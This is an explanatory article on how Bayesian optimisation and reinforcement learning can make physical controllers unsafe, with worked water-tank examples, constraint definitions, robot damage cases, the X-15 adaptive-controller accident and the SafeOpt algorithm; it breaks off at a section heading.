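# Reliability of Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning as a safety concern in real-world control systems

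## Control loops, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning

Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning are methods for improving an automatic controller by trial and error. A computer tries a setting or an action on a machine or a simulation of one, measures what happens, and uses the result to decide what to try next. Engineers have used these methods on drones, legged robots, engines, machine tools and powered prostheses. Both methods raise safety concerns because a bad trial on a physical system can damage equipment or injure people nearby, and because a controller that did well in training can still do badly in service.

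### A tank and its controller

A system of water tanks can illustrate most of the vocabulary in this section. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren, 2023) uses two tanks, one above the other. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains through a small hole into the lower tank, which drains into a container. The task is to keep the water in the lower tank at a chosen level.

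The *plant* is the physical system under control: here the pump, the tanks and the water. The *controller* is the rule that turns measurements into commands. Every two seconds it reads the water levels and sets the pump voltage, somewhere between 0 and 10 volts. A very simple controller would be

voltage = 5 + 2 × (chosen level − measured level),

with levels in centimetres. If the lower tank stands 1 cm too low, the pump gets 7 volts; if it stands 1 cm too high, 3 volts. The 2 in this formula is the *gain*.

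A plant and controller that affect each other form a *closed loop*. Here, the voltage changes the water level, and the level changes the next voltage. Nobody can judge a gain of 2 from the controller alone. With a gain of 20, a shortfall of a quarter of a centimetre is enough to run the pump at full power, and by the time the lower tank reaches its target level, the upper tank may hold a lot of water that has yet to drain into it.

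### Bayesian optimisation

Somebody has to choose the gain, and Bayesian optimisation automates the choice. It leaves the formula alone and searches for good values of the numbers in it, usually written θ. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, describe a loop that goes roughly like this:

1. Run the closed loop with parameters θ for a fixed stretch of time, called an *episode*, and record it.
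2. Boil the recording down to one number, the cost J(θ). For the tank this could be the average distance from the chosen level plus a charge for pump effort.
3. Fit a *Gaussian process* to all the costs so far. This is a statistical model that gives, for each untried θ, a predicted cost μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ) expressing how unsure the prediction is.
4. Score every candidate θ with an *acquisition function*, which combines μ and σ into a single measure of how useful a trial there would be. The best-scoring θ is the next one to run.

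The Gaussian process assumes that settings close together produce similar costs. A function called the kernel determines how quickly that similarity fades with distance. σ is small near settings that the plant has already run and large far from all of them, where μ drifts back to a default value because the data provide little information.

One of the simplest acquisition functions selects the θ with the lowest value of μ(θ) − βσ(θ), where the confidence multiplier β sets how many standard deviations to subtract. Suppose a gain of 3 has a predicted cost of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a gain of 9 has a predicted cost of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. With β = 2 the scores are 3.6 and 3.0, so the pump runs next with a gain of 9, even though its predicted cost is higher. With β = 0.5 the scores are 3.9 and 4.5, so the pump runs with a gain of 3.

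Choosing the 9 is *exploration*, which means trying a setting or action with an uncertain outcome in order to learn from it. Exploration can be unsafe here because the formula accounts for cost and uncertainty but not for the risk that the tank overflows. A setting whose cost is hard to predict will often have a hard-to-predict effect on the water level too.

The payoff is speed. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, tune one gain of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Each trial lasts 30 seconds, and the search finds a near-optimal gain after five iterations. In the version of the same example that Stenger and colleagues give, the search starts from three random trials and soon runs a gain at the very edge of the permitted range, partly because the model predicts a lower cost there and partly because no trial has been near it. On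 a simulated cart this costs nothing. (Variants of the method that avoid unsafe trials exist, though few hardware studies use them.)

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually does away with the fixed formula. It calls the controller a *policy*, and the policy is typically a neural network whose output is the command. At each step the policy receives the *state* of the plant, issues an *action*, and gets back a *reward*, a number that scores the step. Training changes the network so as to increase the expected sum of rewards,

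r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ is a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

For the double tank, the state was the two water levels, the action was the pump voltage, and the reward was minus the distance between the lower tank's level and the target level. The policy also took the target level as an input, because it changed between episodes. Zhang and colleagues used a network with layers of 128 units, which has well over ten thousand adjustable weights, compared with the two numbers in the formula above. They set γ to 0.99, so with one step every two seconds, a reward ten minutes ahead counts for about 5% of an immediate one.

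During training, the algorithm explores by adding random noise to each voltage. After a batch of episodes, it calculates which deviations led to more reward than expected and shifts the weights to make those more likely. Then it discards the batch and collects another with the new policy. Another algorithm, which Schoellig and colleagues use on the cart and pole, explores by picking a random push with some fixed probability. They note that performance during training is erratic and can get worse for a while before it improves.

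Even controlling the level of a water tank is hard for reinforcement learning. A freshly initialised network does not respond systematically to the chosen level, so the early data contain little information about how to reach it. Zhang and colleagues found that standard methods learned slowly and sometimes failed completely. They therefore added the network's output to that of a crude proportional controller like the one above, and set the network's last layer to zero at the start, so that training begins with a controller that at least moves the water level in the right direction.

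They repeated the simulated training with ten different seeds. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run, such as the initial weights and exploration noise. Two runs of the same code with different seeds can produce quite different policies, so a single run is weak evidence about a method.

The real tanks could overflow, but the simulation left this out and the reward had no term for it. A spill from the upper tank therefore affected the reward only by changing the level in the lower tank.

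### Where the trials happen

Stenger and colleagues point out that Bayesian optimisation of a controller is technically a special case of reinforcement learning that searches for a policy and scores whole episodes instead of single steps. In practice, it usually tunes fewer than ten parameters of a controller whose structure engineers already understand, so tens of trials can be enough. Deep reinforcement learning can learn behaviour that no hand-chosen formula can express, but it trains thousands or millions of weights and typically needs millions of interactions.

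Few machines would survive millions of exploratory interactions, and few owners would pay for them. Even 15,000 steps on the real double tank take more than eight hours of pumping. Robotics researchers therefore usually train the policy in simulation and then transfer it to the hardware, although some groups train on the machine itself.

Bayesian optimisation mostly runs its trials on the hardware, so its typical accident is a bad trial. Reinforcement learning mostly runs its trials in a simulator, where crashes do no physical damage. Its typical accident happens later, when the finished policy controls a real plant that differs from the simulated one.

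### Safe when?

Calling a learning method "safe" can mean several things, depending on when the safety has to hold. Each meaning involves a *safety constraint*, which is a limit on some measured quantity, such as a maximum water level. A *violation* occurs when the system breaks that limit.

The weakest safety requirement applies only to the final controller, which must respect the limit. Constrained Bayesian optimisation takes this approach. Designers add limits because optimising the objective alone can produce useless controllers (if the aim is to save energy, the best controller has all its gains at zero and does nothing), and they accept violations during the search because these help to locate the limit. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many constrained reinforcement learning algorithms similarly ensure safety only once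 they have converged, and may violate the constraints while they learn.

A safe final result is enough when learning takes place in a simulator, but in a chemical reactor with a critical temperature, every trial during learning must be safe as well. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, ask for both, citing the cost of hardware failures during learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly. Safe trials are much harder to achieve than a safe result because the algorithm can't find the limit by exceeding it. It needs a safe setting to start from and has to infer where the limit is from trials that stay below it.

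A water-tank rig shows how much depends on the limit. In *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints* (2024), the experimenters tuned controllers on real tanks with a search that makes only small steps from its current setting. With a maximum of 7.5 litres per tank, most settings were acceptable and every trial stayed within the limit. Under another constraint, which many settings broke, three trials ended in an emergency stop: two while the search was exploring and one when it moved to a setting it had judged an improvement. The search was just as cautious both times. (The emergency stop is also worth noticing. It turned what might have been an accident into an aborted experiment, and it was no part of the learning method.)

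The remaining requirement is that the controller stays safe in operation, which neither a safe result nor a safe record of trials guarantees. Each trial covers only the conditions of one episode. Later, an operator may ask for a level that no trial included, limescale may narrow the hole in the lower tank, or the pump may wear. For policies trained in a simulator, conditions differ from the first day of operation. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) write in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* that policies trained purely in simulation frequently prove unsafe or unreliable on hardware. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a policy meets its safety constraints, either during training or after deployment.

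Some states satisfy every constraint but make a future violation unavoidable, as Schoellig and colleagues point out. In the double tank, suppose the water in the lower tank is just under its limit and the water in the upper tank is higher. Water then enters the lower tank faster than it leaves, so the level will keep rising even if the controller switches the pump off at once. The controller therefore has to stay among the states from which it can keep respecting the limit, rather than only check that the current level is acceptable.

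### How strict is the limit?

The limit itself is also ambiguous. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of strictness. Let cₖ be the water level at time step k minus the maximum level, so a positive value is a violation.

A limit that must always hold requires cₖ ≤ 0 at every step. A limit that must hold with a stated probability requires Pr(cₖ ≤ 0) ≥ p, with p = 0.999, for instance. A limit on average requires only that the expected value of some accumulated cost, such as the number of steps spent above the maximum, is below a threshold d. Brunke and colleagues put this last kind at their lowest safety level, alongside methods that merely add a penalty for violations to the objective. One system can have more than one kind of limit. For example, the pump's 10-volt limit is absolute whatever the software does, while the designer may treat the water level more leniently.

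A safety probability should be stated with the period it covers. The formula above applies to each step separately. If the chosen level changes every 400 seconds, as it did for the simulated tank, there are 200 steps between changes. If each step had a 99.9% chance of staying within the limit and the steps were independent, the chance of completing all 200 without a violation would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The true figure would differ because steps in a tank are not independent (a high level now makes a high level in two seconds likely), but a reader who takes "99.9% safe" to describe the whole period could be badly wrong. Mestres and colleagues avoid this by requiring the plant to stay inside the safe region for the whole episode, from the first step to the last, with probability at least 1 − δ.

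A controller can meet a limit on average damage while individual episodes far exceed it, which matters to anyone who owns only one machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a toy problem in which one action, "left", earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and the other action, "right", ends the episode. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with damage of exactly 5. When only the *expected* damage must stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Average damage is still 5, but about a third of the episodes exceed that, and about one in forty reaches 20 or more.

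(The strict version in this example is itself a slightly unusual kind of "always". It permits damage and forbids only going over the budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as a separate formulation, in which the accumulated cost must stay under a threshold with probability 1. That suits wear or heating. It does not suit a collision.)

Mestres and colleagues point out that a limit on expected cost, with a suitable choice of cost, can imply a limit on the probability of a violation without being equivalent to it. For example, suppose the cost of an episode is the number of steps spent above the maximum level, and the expected cost must stay below 0.01. Any episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so at most 1% of episodes can contain one. However, a policy that violates the maximum in 1% of episodes, and stays above it for 50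 steps each time, has an expected cost of 0.5. It meets the 1% target but exceeds the limit on expected cost by a factor of 50. That limit is therefore severe, and a designer who loosens it to get better performance gives up the bound on how often violations occur.

A safety claim about a learning controller therefore has to state both when the limit holds and how strictly. Vignola and colleagues, for example, prove that their method keeps the policy safe throughout learning, with high probability. This is the stricter requirement on timing, and it rules out much of what ordinary reinforcement learning does. But the proof limits only expected cost. In every episode, the policy's average cost over the noise and starting conditions stays below the threshold, though the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed it.

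## How a learning controller can damage a physical system

A simulator can undo a crash by resetting a few variables. On a real machine, someone has to pick the robot up, check it for damage and put it back at the start, which means standing next to a machine that is still experimenting with its actions. *Leave no Trace* (2017) calls this manual intervention a hard reset and tries to make it rarer by training a second policy to return the system to its starting conditions. Recognising that the system is stuck is also difficult. The method treats a state as irreversible once the second policy has failed N times to get out of it. A large N means fewer calls for human help but more episodes in which the system is stuck and learns nothing.

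*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur directly on the hardware, notes that a poor policy makes the robot fall and that falls quickly damage it. The algorithm therefore had to learn from few trials. Nor do failures necessarily teach much: *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) points out that failure states are often uninformative for the learner. (A robot on its back produces a lot of data about lying on its back.)

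### A trial that makes the loop unstable

Take a simplified tank whose pump can add or remove water. Let x be the distance of the water level from its target, in centimetres, and u the change the pump makes in one step:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with u(k) = −K x(k), so x(k+1) = (1 − K) x(k).

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − K. With K = 1, the error vanishes in one step. With K = 1.9, the factor is −0.9, so each step overshoots the target by 90% of the previous error, and about 4% of the original error is left after 30 steps. With K = 2.1, the factor is −1.1, and the error grows about 17-fold in 30 steps. The boundary is K = 2, where the level swings back and forth forever by the same amount.

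The physical cause is overcorrection. After each measurement, the pump moves more than twice the necessary water before the controller measures again. The sampling rate therefore matters as much as the gain. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (Mishra, Wu and Xu, 2026) derives the corresponding limit for a simple model of a robot joint. For a joint with a time constant of one second, the formula allows a proportional gain of up to 199 if the controller samples every 10 milliseconds, but only 99 if it samples every 20. Halving the sampling rate to save computing power can therefore make a stable system unstable even if the gain stays the same.

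Now suppose a Bayesian optimiser is looking for the best K. Each trial starts 1 cm off target and lasts 30 steps, and the cost is the sum of the squared errors. Five cautious trials give:

| K | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.19 |

The parabola 1 + 1.2(K − 1)² fits all five costs to within 0.01. At K = 2.1 it predicts a cost of about 2.5, but the true cost is about 1,750. A trial at K = 1.9 would give some warning, because its cost is 5.3 and the parabola predicts 2.0. But that trial requires the optimiser to run the tank within 5% of the boundary.

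More trials at safe values of K may not help either. A second tank could be identical to the first except that a pipe bursts if the pump tries to move the level by more than 1.5 cm in one step. When a trial starts 1 cm off target, the largest command is the first one, and its size is K. Every trial with K up to 1.5 therefore produces the same record on both tanks, although the second fails just above 1.5 and the first at 2. No analysis of those trials alone can distinguish the tanks. That requires an assumption about the plant, as does every guarantee of safe exploration.

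The full recording contains more information than the cost. At K = 0.8 the error shrinks to a fifth at each step, so an engineer who assumes that the tank is linear can calculate from a single trial that the limit on K is 2. Mishra and colleagues use formulas of this kind, together with a short test run, to screen gains before a full evaluation. In simulation the screen rejected 11.6% of randomly chosen gains. It would not have protected the second tank, because none of the formulas includes that tank's pipe.

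Real pumps also have a maximum flow, which limits how far an instability can grow. If the pump can move the level by at most 1 cm per step, then at K = 2.1 a small disturbance grows until the level swings about half a centimetre either side of the target. The growth stops there because the pump is already at full power, reversing direction at every step. Control engineers call a self-sustaining oscillation like this a *limit cycle*. A cost function based only on the water level includes the half-centimetre error but not the pump's reversals.

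### An action that makes a later violation unavoidable

The double tank had states of this kind, in which the upper tank held too much water for the lower one to stay below its limit. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the kerb. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car needs about 31 metres to stop, so its last chance to avoid the collision was 30 metres earlier, when it was not violating any constraint.

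*Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines the *viability kernel* as the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for all time. Once the system leaves the kernel, it fails within finite time whatever the controller does. Failure is usually easy to define (the robot is on the ground), but the kernel is hard to find because it depends on how the plant moves and how strong its actuators are. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a car that hasn't crashed yet but will, because its engine is too weak to climb the slope it is on. With a stronger engine, the same position and speed could be safe.

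This makes it hard for a learning algorithm to find the action at fault. The penalty comes at impact, and the actions just before impact may have been the best ones available. *A Learnable Safety Measure* tries to provide an earlier signal by estimating the share of available actions that would keep the system inside the kernel. That share shrinks as the system approaches the kernel's edge, before any failure occurs. Using the estimate significantly reduced failures even while the algorithm was still learning it.

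### Wear, heat and actuators at their limits

In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained standard reinforcement learning agents on a toy problem almost the same as the tank above, in which the ideal action equals the measured error (K = 1). The agents instead learned to act almost like an on-off switch, pushing hard one way and then hard the other. The standard formulation of reinforcement learning has no penalty for moving an actuator, and the agents seemed unable to unlearn the switching once they had picked it up early in training.

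Policies from an earlier training method tracked the pilot's commands decently in simulation, but on a real quadrotor their motor commands also oscillated, so fast that the motors overheated or the drone could not fly at all. Mysore and colleagues added two penalties to the training objective, one on the difference between successive actions and one on the difference between actions for similar states. This cut the drone's power consumption by almost 80%. The smoother policies scored slightly lower rewards on some simulated benchmarks because they reached their targets more slowly.

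In buildings the damage takes longer to appear. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) describes learned heating and ventilation controllers that switch rapidly for minimal short-term gains and wear out valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) penalised jerky commands in a building controller and cut equipment switching by 60%. Switching is only a proxy for wear, but a sensible one, because equipment failures would take years to observe.

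Too little variation can also damage an actuator, when a controller holds it at its limit. Many industrial controllers contain an integral term, which adds up past errors and pushes harder the longer an error lasts. If the actuator is already at full power, the sum keeps growing to no effect. When the error finally changes sign, the actuator stays at full power until the sum has run down, and the plant overshoots. This effect is called windup, and Mishra and colleagues regard it as a routine operating condition in robotics. Staying at full power wears the actuator and leaves it no spare power to counter a disturbance.

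### A cost function that leaves out a danger

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained small humanoid robots in simulation to play football. The policies learned dynamic gaits and hard kicks, and on the real robots the impacts broke gears in the knees. The policies also tended to lean forward, which made walking faster in the simulator but made the real robot fall on its face. The researchers added a penalty on torque peaks above 5 newton-metres in the affected joints and a reward for staying within 11.5° of upright. After that, the policies "rarely broke knee gears", though the breakages did not stop entirely.

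The training had worked correctly. Harder kicks make for better football, and the reward did not penalise damage to the gears until somebody added a term for it. When dangerous behaviour improves performance, an objective that leaves out the danger in effect rewards that behaviour.

Penalising a hazard in the reward may not prevent it if the hazard builds up slowly. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 walked at 1 m/s with 5 kg on its back. Under an ordinary learned policy, the robot shut itself down after 19 minutes because a motor had overheated. The reward for that policy already penalised joint power and an uneven spread of power across the joints, but the robot shuts down when its hottest motor crosses a temperature threshold, and neither term measures that motor's temperature.

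Adding motor temperature to the reward would barely have helped, because a training episode lasts a few seconds and motors heat up much more slowly. An extra 10 watts of heat in a motor raises its temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds and by about 20 degrees in the long run. Ségas and colleagues instead built a thermal model of the robot, calculated the temperature each motor would eventually settle at if the current gait continued, and penalised the highest of these predicted temperatures. With the same load, the robot then walked for 174 minutes until its battery was empty, with the hottest motor 14 °C below the shutdown threshold.

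Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, used a different method on another quadruped, a Unitree A1 carrying 3 kg. They kept the original policy unchanged and trained a second one to correct its actions according to the motors' thermal state. The original policy overheated the motors in about 5 minutes. With the corrections, the robot walked for more than 13 minutes.

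### A measurement that is wrong

Suppose the level sensor in the simplified tank always reads 1 cm low. With K = 1, the controller brings the *reading* to the target in one step and holds it there. The recorded cost is as low as possible, but the water is 1 cm too high, perhaps above its limit. Further trials will not reveal the error because the optimiser scores every trial with the same sensor.

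Random noise is less treacherous, but it shrinks the range of gains that are usable in practice. If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation s, the water level ends up fluctuating with standard deviation

s × √(K / (2 − K)).

If the sensor noise has standard deviation s, the tank level varies with a standard deviation of s at a controller gain of K = 1 and 4.4 times s at K = 1.9. With half a centimetre of noise, the level at K = 1.9 therefore has a standard deviation of more than 2 cm, although it would settle if there were no noise. A reading can also be accurate but late. On the Minitaur robot, hardware delays and missing measurements meant that the policy's input no longer fully described the robot's state, and learning suffered significantly.

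### What safe learning methods take on

Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two sources of unsafe behaviour. The first is that the designer can define unsafe behaviour but doesn't know the plant well enough to predict which actions will cause it. The second is that the designer has specified the wrong objective, so unsafe behaviour would occur even with a perfect model. His thesis deals with the first problem because it is easier to analyse, and the field has largely made the same choice.

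When the plant is unknown, a learning controller may run an unstable trial or enter a state from which the system cannot recover. Safe learning methods address both problems directly. Safe Bayesian optimisation tries to avoid unstable trials, crash-aware variants learn from trials that had to stop early, and safety filters keep the system in states from which it can recover. Berkenkamp contrasts these methods with ordinary random exploration, which eventually tries every action and so is likely to break a limit.

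A smoothness penalty or a temperature limit works well against wear, but somebody has to think of it and express it in a form that the training can respond to. A method that is certain to respect every listed limit can still break a knee gear if the list doesn't include torque. The safe Bayesian optimisation methods that Stenger and colleagues review assume that measurement noise is random and either limited in size or well behaved. A sensor with a constant error violates that assumption without warning, so the designer has to add a second sensor or an independent cut-out.

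### X-15 Flight 3-65-97

Public records of accidents with learned controllers are sparse. Much of the documentation is in research papers that mention broken gears or hot motors while describing a fix. These papers are weak evidence of how often such damage happens, because a laboratory can replace a broken part without reporting it, and a company has little reason to publish. Investigators have documented one older accident with a self-adjusting controller in far more detail.

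The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight controller called the MH-96, which followed a fixed rule for raising and lowering a few gains in flight. It was not modern machine learning, since it had no neural network or reward and fitted no statistical model to data.

The gains had to change with air density. Near the top of a flight, the control surfaces have almost no air to push against, so the controller needs a very high gain. The same gain in denser air makes the aircraft unstable. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 raised its gain until the system began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. In the tank, this would mean raising K gradually towards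 2 and lowering it whenever the level began to oscillate.

The adaptive controller worked well on most of its 65 flights. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two fixed-gain aircraft, especially during re-entry. But the controller's rule for adjusting the gain depended on measuring one small oscillation correctly. Electrical noise, turbulence or the pilot's own commands could resemble this oscillation and push the gain down just when the aircraft needed it. Large, fast commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose past the stable limit. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when pitch control used up all their movement, none was left for roll. NASA describes two flights on which this briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

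On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 carried an experimental moving probe, driven by an off-the-shelf motor, in a wingtip pod. According to NASA (2015), the probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and the designers assumed it would also work higher up. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct what followed. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments, and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers.

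Meanwhile the aircraft was turning away from its direction of flight. NASA's *Michael J. Adams* explains that the control room had no heading display, and the ground controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape". About half a minute later, Adams radioed that he was in a spin, at around Mach 5. The X-15 had no spin recovery procedure, but within another half minute the aircraft had gone from the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth across their full range at maximum speed. Its gain failed to drop as the air thickened. After 17 seconds of this, the aircraft broke apart and Adams died.

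The 1967 accident board attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, and the break-up to the MH-96. The instrument had two display modes, and the pilot, Adams, may have mistaken one for the other. Barshi and colleagues agree about the break-up but shift much of the remaining blame away from Adams, because management had not required anyone to test the experiment under flight conditions and ground control did not abort the mission despite clear signs of malfunction. They also found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. However, they think that Adams, under an extreme workload, forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

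The adaptive controller destroyed an X-15 that was already in serious trouble for other reasons. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) nevertheless calls the accident the only one in aerospace to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the flight with a reconstructed MH-96. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two combined pitch and roll surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off heading, as the real one had, then went into a spinning dive with the controller's gains oscillating. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof recovered from the same fault. The simulation is far too limited to support their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have ended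 safely with such a controller, because the 80% figure is an assumption and the model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking early in the real flight or the recovery from the spin.

NASA drew a more modest design lesson for its Space Launch System rocket. The adaptive part of the control system sits on top of a conventional fixed-gain controller and is tied directly to classical stability margins. In 2013, engineers flew the system on an F/A-18 jet through more than 100 test trajectories. Jeb Orr, who worked on the reanalysis of the X-15 accident, thinks that designers who relied only on simulation might never have found the aircraft's limit cycle, which a pencil-and-paper method from the early twentieth century predicts.

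## How safe Bayesian optimisation chooses what to try

Past trials alone can't show which untried settings are safe, so a safe search has to assume something about the plant. SafeOpt, the best-known method, assumes a limit on how quickly results can get worse as the setting changes. If a measured quantity was well above its safe minimum at one setting, then under that assumption nearby settings must be safe too, and the search can try one of them next.

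Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), with robots and medical treatment in mind. For instance, doctors who stimulate an injured spinal cord can start with patterns similar to those they know are safe, then gradually try less similar ones.

### One round of SafeOpt

The original version uses a single function f(x) to measure how well setting x works. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least some threshold h. For a controller, f could be the largest acceptable cost minus the cost of the trial, with h = 0.

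The user supplies a finite list of candidate settings, at least one of which is known to be safe, and a *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that f can change per unit of distance between settings. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. For each candidate, compute a lower bound l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x). If an earlier round gave a tighter bound, keep the earlier one.
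2. Enlarge the safe set. A candidate x joins if some setting s already in the set satisfies l(s) − L·d(s, x) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
3. Find the *potential maximisers*, the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. Any other safe setting is worse than one the search already has.
4. Find the *expanders*, the safe settings s for which u(s) − L·d(s, x) ≥ h for at least one x outside the safe set. If f(s) turned out to be as high as its upper bound, x would become safe.
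5. Among the maximisers and expanders, run the setting with the widest gap between its two bounds.

The search can stop once the widest gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε. It then returns the safe setting with the highest lower bound.

Suppose h = 0 and L = 2, and after a trial at a gain of 1.0 the Gaussian process gives μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2 there. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A fall from 0.4 to 0 at the maximum rate of 2 takes a distance of 0.2, so every gain from 0.8 to 1.2 joins the safe set. With β = 3.5, the lower bound is 0.1, and the safe set runs from 0.95 to 1.05. With β = 4, no new gain qualifies until further trials have reduced σ.

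The upper bound with β = 2 is 1.2, which would be enough to certify gains up to 0.6 away. The gain of 1.0 is therefore an expander if the list contains any gain more than 0.2 and at most 0.6 away from it. Testing the gain of 1.0 again might show that f is well above its lower bound there, in which case the safe set would grow.

Sui and colleagues tested a simpler rule that ignores expanders and always runs the safe setting that looks most promising. On 100 random functions, it did worse on average than SafeOpt because it sometimes skipped poor settings just above the threshold and so never discovered the better ones beyond them. In another test, which used recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, an ordinary search soon picked electrode configurations below the threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the configurations it could reach.

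### The theorem and its assumptions

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold together. Every trial is safe, however long the search runs, and after a finite number of trials the recommended setting is within ε of the best one that the search could safely reach. The user chooses δ and ε. The proof assumes that:

- the list of candidate settings is finite, and f stays the same throughout the search (other versions deal with plants that change over time);
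- there is at least one starting setting, and all the starting settings really are safe;
- f never changes faster than L per unit of distance, and the user knows L;
- the *RKHS norm* of f is below a known bound B. This norm measures how complex f is relative to the chosen kernel, so a function with bumps much narrower than the kernel allows for has a large norm;
- the measurement noise averages zero, whatever has happened so far, and never exceeds a fixed size;
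- β follows a formula that depends on B, δ, the number of trials and the amount of information that trials can provide about f.

The probability in the theorem comes from the measurement noise. The function f is fixed, and the result holds for every f that satisfies the assumptions. The theorem doesn't give the probability that the assumptions are true, and in practice L and B are often guesses.

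The settings a search can "safely reach" are the initial settings plus those it can add in repeated steps. At each step, the search is assumed to have learned f to within ε at every setting in the set, and it adds every setting it can then certify as safe using the Lipschitz constant. The steps end when no new setting qualifies. A better setting may exist outside this set, but no search that learns f only to within ε could certify it by these steps.

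The original formula for β is extremely cautious. It sets

β² = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial and γ is the information term. At the tenth trial, with δ = 0.1 and γ = 1, β is at least 171. In the example above, this would put the lower bound at about −33, and no new gain would ever qualify. Later proofs allow much smaller values. In most practical applications, as Stenger and colleagues found, researchers simply set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee but may still make the search cautious.

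### Tuning a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned two gains, one multiplying the drone's position error and the other its velocity. The sum of the two products set the drone's commanded pitch angle. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and the penalty combined its errors in position, speed and attitude with the control effort.

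In this experiment, a trial counted as safe if it did not perform significantly worse than the starting controller, which was stable but performed poorly. This criterion was meant to exclude unstable controllers, which were expected to perform very poorly within five seconds. The minimum acceptable performance had to be slightly below the starting controller's, because otherwise no neighbouring setting could have qualified as safe.

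The list contained 10,000 pairs of gains, including some that would certainly crash the drone. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with one of those, because the model was most uncertain there. The safe search, with β = 2, began with three trials close to the starting gains, then spread out in larger steps, and finally concentrated on the best region. None of its 30 trials fell below the threshold, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly.

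Berkenkamp and colleagues left out the Lipschitz constant L, which would have been another number to tune. They count a setting as safe if its own lower bound is at or above the threshold, l(x) ≥ h. Suppose the model predicts μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.25 at one untried gain, and μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3 at another slightly further from past trials. With h = 0 and β = 2, the lower bounds are 0.1 and −0.1, so only the first gain counts as safe. The kernel replaces L because it determines how quickly σ grows with distance from past trials. For the drone, they chose a kernel under which changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could change performance substantially.

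This version requires one fewer guess but relies more heavily on the kernel. In *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) prove that the theorem's safety guarantee still applies to this version if the remaining assumptions hold. They could not easily prove that it explores everything it can safely reach.

### Separate safety functions

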